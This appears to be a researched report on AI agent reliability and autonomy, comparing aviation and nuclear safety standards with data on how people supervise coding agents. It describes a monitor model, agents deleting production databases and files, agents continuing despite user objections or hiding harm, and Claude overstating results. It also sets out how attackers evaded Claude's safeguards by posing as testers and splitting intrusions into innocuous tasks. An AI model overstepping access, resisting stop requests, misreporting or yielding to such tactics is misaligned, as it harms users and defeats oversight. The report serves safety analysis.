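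Most Americans seem to share Anthropic's view of the technology. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,976 adults in which 75% said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% favoured research without deployment. More than half had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so their answers reflect general attitudes more than considered views on the case.

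Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The outcome will affect how far the government can penalise a company that refuses such work, but it will not stop the Pentagon from buying models from suppliers that accept any lawful use. The limit on those models' autonomy would depend on the Pentagon's own testing and reviews, and on how readily its officials waive them.

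## What do aviation, nuclear power and similar fields require before they trust automation?

The rules for civil aircraft, unlike the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, set numerical limits on how often systems may fail. European and American regulators require an airliner's manufacturer to work out what each possible system failure would do, and they require failures with worse effects to be rarer.

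### One failure in a billion hours

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

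Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure from accident records. Airliners had historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

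As with the break-even rule, the tolerable failure rate falls as the loss rises, but here the gain doesn't affect it. An airline can't use a less reliable flight computer just because a route is profitable. Nuclear regulators use similar targets. The American benchmark for damage to a reactor's core is one event per 10,000 years of that reactor's operation. At that rate, the world's 440 or so reactors would together have one about every 23 years.

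These limits depend on judging correctly how severe a failure would be. MCAS, software in Boeing's 737 MAX, could push the nose down without the pilots' input. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure rather than a catastrophic one. According to the Indonesian investigators' report on the Lion Air crash of October 2018, the company had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within three seconds. On that flight, one faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly until the crew lost control. That crash and another less than five months later killed 346 people.

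Manufacturers reach one in a billion on paper largely by adding backups. If a unit fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup does the same, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that regulators' reliance on this reasoning leads to imperfect predictions. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash, which stopped all four engines. The crew restarted them and landed safely.

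Regulators require software to be developed and tested carefully, rather than to meet a set failure probability, because engineers have no accepted way to calculate one. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs must trace the code to written requirements and test every condition that can change one of the program's decisions. Little of an AI model can be traced this way, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote individually.

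### Why testing can't supply the number

Testing could fill the gap if failures were common enough to count. If a system fails in a fraction f of independent trials, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f.

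This is the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

A system that fails during the test needs more trials. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials with no failures, about 47,000 with one failure, and 63,000 with two.

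Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Traffic accidents in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show that its cars are no deadlier, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years. If the cars were about as deadly as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, and safer cars would need even more miles.

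Testing aircraft software for very rare failures would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

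Butler and Finelli also examined a possible short cut, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls with each bug fix and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Having separate teams write several versions and letting them vote does not help either. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify the assumption that such versions fail independently. The same difficulty limits voting among copies of an AI model.

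Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could verify even this target in about 16 months. Many AI agents are closer to this case than to a flight computer. An operator can run thousands of copies at once, so running 30,000 trials is easier than finding 30,000 tasks that resemble the real work and having someone judge whether the agent did each one correctly.

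The model must also stay the same for the length of the test. Suppose an operator gives an agent 1,000 real tasks a day, and the developer replaces the underlying model every 90 days. The operator then sees at most 90,000 tasks from each version, which is too few to show that the failure rate is below about one in 30,000, even if the agent never fails. At 100 tasks a day, the limit is one in 3,000. Results from the old version are still some evidence about the new one, which will probably do well on many of the same tasks, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US standards agency by the researchers behind the twelve reliability metrics, warns that larger models can be less consistent than smaller ones because they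 have more ways to approach a task.

Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, points out that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks the distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years, and concludes that "widespread deployment will be the true test". The public would then bear the risk that the test was supposed to rule out. Something like this has happened with Waymo, a sister company of Google, whose driverless cars had covered 127 million miles by September 2025. That was enough to show that they had far fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but not enough to establish their death rate.

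### Learning from accidents

Airliners are nevertheless about as reliable as the targets require. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer infers from the accident record that their critical systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. He argues that testing and calculation can't account for this, because each further nine of reliability requires engineers to foresee events ten times rarer.

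Commercial aviation became reliable over decades by investigating its crashes and near misses and correcting what the tests had missed. In 1929 it had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. Downer, in a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. The method worked only because manufacturers kept to one basic design and delayed or gave up attractive new materials and technologies. If they had redesigned the airliner every few years, the lessons of old crashes would not have applied to the aircraft in service.

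That is a discouraging precedent for AI agents, whose developers change the design constantly. But agents fail much more often than airliners do, and most of those failures kill nobody, so developers have far more to learn from.

### How an aircraft carrier avoids mistakes

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that do complex, dangerous work where failure is unacceptable. Their examples were an electricity grid, air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. Organisations like these, which run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents, became known as high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes carrier crews of mostly very young sailors, nearly all of whom leave within about forty months.

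For each landing, the crew sets the four engines that control the braking cables. A setting too heavy for the aircraft can tear out its tailhook, and one too light can let it roll off the deck into the sea. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong one. By the rule of three, that puts the rate of such errors below three in a million. Rochlin and colleagues estimated about one serious uncorrected error in a million, based on the recollections of experienced crew across the fleet.

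The crew achieved this mainly by having several people monitor the same task. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, and two other stations repeat the settings. As many as a dozen people listen in, and most of them know each other's jobs and react at once to anything unusual. Authority also moves to whoever sees the problem. Despite the ship's steep military hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck has a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors don't punish a sailor who is wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who is right.

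All this depends on constant practice. When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw greater risks to people and equipment.

*Managing the Unexpected* (Weick and Sutcliffe, 2007) turned such observations into five principles for organisations in general. Managers should pay attention to small failures, distrust simple explanations, stay in touch with front-line work, prepare to recover from errors, and let experts decide, whatever their rank. The book illustrates the first two with a fire that park staff lit at Cerro Grande, New Mexico, in May 2000 to clear dry undergrowth. Four such fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. The man in charge had rated the difficulty on a scale of 1 to 3 that someone had posted online by mistake. The right scale ran to 5 and would have shown that the burn was beyond his qualifications. When the flames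 proved hard to put out, he sent an exhausted crew home, and a dispatcher delayed his request for a fresh one. Any one of these warnings would have been easy to act on. The fire destroyed 235 homes and did $1 billion of damage.

Such habits can also lapse quickly. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing-school ship and killed nine people. The sonar operator and a technician did not question their captain, although their jobs required it, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003).

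### Perrow's objection

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1984) that good habits cannot make some technologies safe. These systems are interactively complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. He called their accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, even if they are rare.

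Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut the pumps back, and about half the core melted.

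Perrow also argued that adding safeguards can make a system less safe, because each one adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed for extra safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. In 1986, NASA managers felt safer launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold because the joints in its boosters had a second seal, but the cold disabled both seals and the shuttle exploded.

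Accident records don't fit Perrow's theory neatly. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) notes that Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most dangerous systems. But airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Mining and oil refining, which he rated as less prone to accidents, have worse safety records.

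The carrier researchers' evidence is no stronger. They picked organisations with good records and described their habits without checking whether organisations with bad records shared them. The systems they studied were also not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) concludes that the safety of these systems supports Perrow's argument instead of refuting it, and adds that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities.

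On balance, the evidence supports Perrow's account of what makes a system dangerous, but not his conclusion that accidents are unavoidable. Engineers can often loosen the coupling between a system's parts. For an AI agent, that might mean a delay before a payment goes out, a copy of the database that the agent can't change, or a limit on how many records it can change in an hour. These measures work even if nobody predicted the mistake.

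Parts that work as designed can still combine to cause an accident, so making each part more reliable is not enough. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander because unfolding its legs produced a brief, normal vibration. The software registered the vibration as contact with the ground, as its specification required, and shut off the engines in mid-air. A team of agents could fail in the same way, even if each one followed its instructions correctly.

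### The pilots of Air France 447

Most automated systems have a person as the final safeguard. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this safeguard weakens as the automation gets better. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave the parts they can't automate to people. The operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails, and people watch badly after about half an hour. When the machine does fail, the operator has to take over at the hardest moment, with skills that have faded from lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

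On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA, the French accident investigators, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft lost its automatic stall protection. The captain was on a rest break. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed down and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute, and the crew could have flown safely through it by holding the nose and engine power steady. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

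The co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and years of ordinary flights on autopilot had given them almost no chance to learn. The BEA also criticised the industry-wide assumption that a surprised crew will first keep control and then find the right procedure. A crew that no longer understands what is happening can lose the ability to do either. After a series of similar incidents, Air France had decided to replace the probes, and the first new ones had arrived six days before the crash.

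Better automation can make a system safer overall even if, as Bainbridge argues, it makes human supervisors worse at catching failures. Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its supervisor, who now has little to do, catches 50% of failures instead of 90%. Uncaught failures fall only by half, from 0.1% of tasks to 0.05%, although the agent fails a tenth as often. Even if the supervisor caught nothing, uncaught failures would only return to 0.1%. The danger is greater when an operator assumes the supervisor still catches 90% of failures and gives the improved agent riskier work.

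### When they did hand over control

These fields leave some decisions to machines. British engineers who developed automatic landing in the 1950s and 1960s aimed for at most one fatal accident in ten million landings, about a tenth of the rate for pilots at the time. An autopilot lands an airliner only at runways with suitable guidance signals and within set wind limits. In the most capable systems, two or more channels check each other, so one can fail in the last seconds before touchdown without causing a loss of control. If a fault appears earlier, the pilots can climb away and try again.

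Nuclear plants shut down automatically when instrument readings cross set limits. The decision is simple, and a stopped reactor is nearly always safer than a running one, provided that cooling continues. British regulators also expect a plant's safety systems to need no human action for about 30 minutes after a fault. This addresses Bainbridge's problem by giving people time to understand the situation before they need to act.

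An aircraft carrier can give its lowest-ranking sailors authority over landings because, as Leveson and colleagues point out, they can only stop a landing, which is almost always safe over an empty sea. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft, so the decision requires knowledge of the surrounding traffic. Similarly, if halting a process is harmless, an operator can let an agent halt it on its own long before letting the agent start it.

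In these cases, engineers kept the task narrow and knew how the equipment could fail, and the system could switch to a safe state when it did. Trust also depends on people reporting what goes wrong. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and controllers report their own mistakes confidentially. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Investigators therefore hear about errors that harmed nobody, which are far more common than crashes.

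### Applying the standards to AI

Aviation regulators are extending these rules to AI gradually. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning afterward, because engineers can apply existing methods more easily to a system that stays fixed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance the same year for AI that assists people or works alongside them, and left more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI. In nuclear power, the American, British and Canadian regulators issued joint principles in September 2024, advising developers to start from established safety engineering and to consider both the AI's degree of autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

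Princeton University's submission directly addresses general-purpose office and coding agents, which the other documents were not written for. It recommends that operators set minimum scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety before an agent leaves the test environment, with higher minimums for a customer-service agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant. Operators should retest at regular intervals, since an update can change how an agent fails without changing its average accuracy. Where no person checks the agent's work, operators should be able to undo its actions.

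The researchers judge that no current agent comes close to the three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) they consider necessary for high-stakes autonomous work. Their benchmark could show that an agent falls short of this standard but not that it meets it, because the larger of their two tests has only 825 runs per agent. By the rule of three, a perfect score would show only that the failure rate is below about 0.4%, and that upper limit would be higher if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

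Researchers at Princeton University also propose a reporting system for agent failures modelled on the one in aviation. Pilots use theirs partly because a prompt report can spare them a penalty. A company that reports that its agent deleted a customer's records may get nothing in return but a lawsuit, so the system for agents would probably need to give some protection to those who report.

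## How much do people let AI agents do unsupervised today?

Anyone who installs a coding agent can turn off its permission requests within seconds, whereas an airline needs a regulator's approval before it lets a new autopilot land its aircraft. Most of the public data on how people use this freedom with agents come from Anthropic, which can follow whole sessions in its coding agent, Claude Code.

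### Approvals, interruptions and long runs

Until August 2026, Claude Code needed the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could choose to approve everything in advance. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything in advance in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

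Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by watching it and stepping in, instead of approving each action. The interruptions are weak evidence for this. Users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context in only 32% of them, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

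The rise in automatic approval also may not mean that individual users came to trust the agent more. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to use automatic approval from the start.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

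Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude classified the actions and found some human involvement in 73% of them. This is an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Agents fail more often on complex work, so if reliability alone decided how closely people supervise them, complex tasks would get more supervision. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

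### Could agents handle more freedom?

The length of runs rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model release, so Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed alongside better models. Existing models could therefore have done more on their own than users allowed, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang".

It also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It adds that METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at nearly five hours, whereas even the longest turns in practice lasted about 42 minutes.

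The comparison with METR shows very little, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because METR's horizon measures how long a task would take a person, while the 42 minutes measure how long the agent ran. If the agent works five times as fast as a person, 42 minutes of its work would take a person three and a half hours. For a user who needs 99% success instead of 50%, the half-life model would lower the limit to about four minutes of human work, so the same 42-minute run could be too short for one user and much too long for another.

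The staff figures are ambiguous because Anthropic released better models during those months. Its employees may have intervened less because the agent had become more reliable, which would support the view that reliability limits what people hand over to agents.

Outside data cast some doubt on the smooth trend. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code use at other companies in spring 2026, found that the longest 0.1% of sessions lasted at least 94 minutes. With Claude Opus 4.6, the longest 0.1% of turns held steady at 70 to 100 minutes. After its successor, Opus 4.7, was released, they soon rose above 150 minutes, then settled near 90. Users seem to have tested the new model's limits and then returned to roughly their old habits. Some of the long runs were also mostly waiting, including one of more than three hours in which the agent was waiting for an automated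 build-and-test process to finish.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the overhang, in which something besides the model's ability affects how long people let it run. It doesn't show that agents could safely have had more freedom. Companies that sell agents have an interest in that stronger claim, and The Decoder notes that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI have promoted a similar message.

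### Do people read what they approve?

In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace users' approvals with an automated check called auto mode. A second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand.

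Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for the change, reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for single actions as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't establish that. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfectly careful user will approve 99%. Someone may also reject a plan just to get a different design. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 review of permission systems, suggests that people may also reject more plans partly because they can understand them. Plans give users much more information than the usual request, which shows a raw command on a single line.

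In an Anthropic experiment that tested attention directly, a research company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

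| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers did worst on the commands for which a backup was needed, although people are often expected to be the backup for an automated check.

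They also became less vigilant during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change.

### How far the result applies

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, so a developer whose own files were at risk would probably catch more. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the result, because it sells the agent and users get more work out of it when it stops less often.

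*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured a much higher catch rate. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Claude Code users face far more requests, written as commands instead of the study's plain language, and few of them are dangerous. The catch rate for a developer working on something valuable is therefore probably between 13.6% and 59.6%.

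One group in Yan's study could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", but when the agent did ask, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond what they had requested.

People can also be confident in checks that don't work. *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 experiment, had 36 participants oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Many missed the defects while feeling highly confident, often because they ran only generic checks. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 Microsoft Research study, a better display of the agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their judgments meaningfully more accurate.

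Auto mode makes mistakes too, and the 89% applies to commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called it "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of critical systems, and still advises people to personally review important changes to live systems.

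### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

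These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode does more harm overall. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would cause serious harm equally often. Users also chose their own mode, and people working on live systems may have preferred to approve each action. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if those users were more careful. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is better evidence.

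For many users, the alternative to auto mode was no check at all. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. An automated check that misses a tenth or a sixth of dangerous actions is a large improvement for these users. A developer who reads every command carefully might lose some protection by switching to auto mode.

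### Agents that companies build for themselves

Companies that build agents for their own staff and customers have been much more cautious. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in live or pilot use and studied 20 cases in depth. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and in 47% it took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment.

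These builders said reliability was their main difficulty, and they restricted their agents' autonomy because of it. One company's agent investigated technical faults and wrote reports for engineers, but could not change the live system. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, a 2026 study of leading models, also attributes such limits to the models' unreliability over long stretches of work.

Companies may limit their agents partly because they can't tell how reliable the agents are. Three quarters of the teams in the case studies had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on methods such as user feedback and monitoring. Without a good measurement, a cautious company will keep a person involved even if the agent no longer needs one. Pan and colleagues also think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice. They collected their data between April and November 2025, and agents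 have improved so much since then that the step counts are probably out of date.

### When agents destroy data

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had a problem with its login details in a test environment. It then used an access token with broad permissions to send the cloud provider a single command that deleted the database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

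Nine seconds is too short for someone watching the agent to notice the mistake and interrupt, but a token that worked only in the test environment would have helped. Operators set an agent's autonomy partly through the access they give it, and they can easily give it more access than they realise.

Even on a trivial task, an agent can destroy valuable files if it has access to them. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes when asked to renumber some pages. The professor recovered them only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions (Cross 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). A month earlier, an unsupervised agent with access to a production server had reportedly wiped a finished season of a Swedish television show (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

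*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including 158 incidents with confirmed harm. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm could not be fully undone. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. Mistakes by the model contributed to the misuse in 168 reports, and weak safeguards in the surrounding software contributed in 218. Many safeguards block particular commands, but an agent can often get the same effect with a different one.

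Public reports of such accidents show that some operators gave agents more access than the agents' reliability justified. The reports can't be used to estimate how often the accidents happen, because people rarely post about tasks that agents complete correctly.

Agents don't always stop when asked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 classification of agent failures, examined 42 incidents in which people had given the agent fairly little autonomy but still failed to regain control. In 25 of them, the agent continued despite the user's objections.

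### Reliability, fatigue or convenience?

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about how they supervise agents. They found evidence for all three explanations.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Watch more closely when the work is important or risky | 70.1% |
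| Would never give an agent full control of the computer | 56.1% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Step back after the agent has performed reliably several times | 31.8% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

Most respondents took the stakes into account, and about a third gave the agent more freedom after it had proved reliable. But a similar share had simply become less careful, and one interviewee admitted to reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than trust. Because these accounts are self-reported, the true share who have become less careful is probably higher.

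Saving time can be a good reason to stop checking requests. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each one, or 22 cents of a developer's time at $100 an hour. Suppose one request in 10,000 would do harm and the developer catches 13.6% of those. By the break-even rule, checking is worthwhile only if the average harm is above about $16,000. For a developer who catches 59.6%, the threshold is about $3,700. It can therefore be reasonable to stop reading requests when working on a backed-up copy of a project, but not when working with access to a live customer database.

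When companies design an agent's work in advance and expect to answer for its mistakes, reliability seems to set the limit on what they let it do unsupervised. Among individual users, reliability mainly affects which actions they refuse outright. How closely they check everything else depends more on fatigue, deadlines and the product's settings.

Default settings may matter most, because many people never change them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that new interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. As a result, users who never decided to trust the agent now let it take most actions without asking. This is because Anthropic found a check that takes less effort than having users review actions themselves and, in its tests, caught more.

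## How far does unreliability hold back attackers?

Attackers don't have to repair the servers their agents crash. This is largely why the attacker in the break-even example could profit from an agent that succeeded once in 500 tries, while the defender needed one that almost never failed. If real attackers face similar costs, unreliability should have held them back less than it has held back companies. It should still restrain attackers who need to stay secret or hit only their target. Public reports from November 2025 to December 2026 allow a rough check of both expectations.

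### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude.

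Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to breaking in, the use of stolen login details to get further, and the final choice of data to take. In its announcement, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

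Claude often overstated what it had found, claiming to have login details that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

By the break-even rule, such operators would have good reason to keep checking even if Claude made far fewer mistakes. Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour, spends ten minutes on each finding and catches 90% of the false ones. If 20% of findings are false, review is worthwhile whenever acting on a false one costs more than about $93. If only 1% are false, the threshold rises only to about $1,850. A spy service could lose months of work if a clumsy login attempt alerted a government agency.

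Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for leaving out the technical traces that other firms would need to look for the same intruders. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* accepted that the group had used agents extensively, but judged the campaign not quite autonomous.

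The 80% to 90% figure also calls for caution because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of activity, and an agent can carry out most of the activity without making most of the decisions. If an agent makes thousands of requests and a person approves five steps, the agent has done nearly all the work, but the person may have made every choice that mattered. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it could have missed planning and checking that the operators did elsewhere. The campaign is good evidence that an agent could do most of the work of an intrusion, but much weaker evidence that it could have managed without people.

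### Google's first fully automated attack

Ten months later, Google said it had still not observed a fully autonomous attack on real targets. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the company's September report, which included one attack that came close. A criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then set up a group of agents, which compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems along the way. A China-linked espionage group had only attempted to build a system for the early stages of an intrusion.

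On 16 November Google reported what it believes is the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the attackers used a system Google calls exploit_agent. It studied security updates for widely used web software, identified the flaws they fixed, and attacked computers whose owners hadn't installed the updates. No person approved the individual attacks. Google found the system on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims, apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education.

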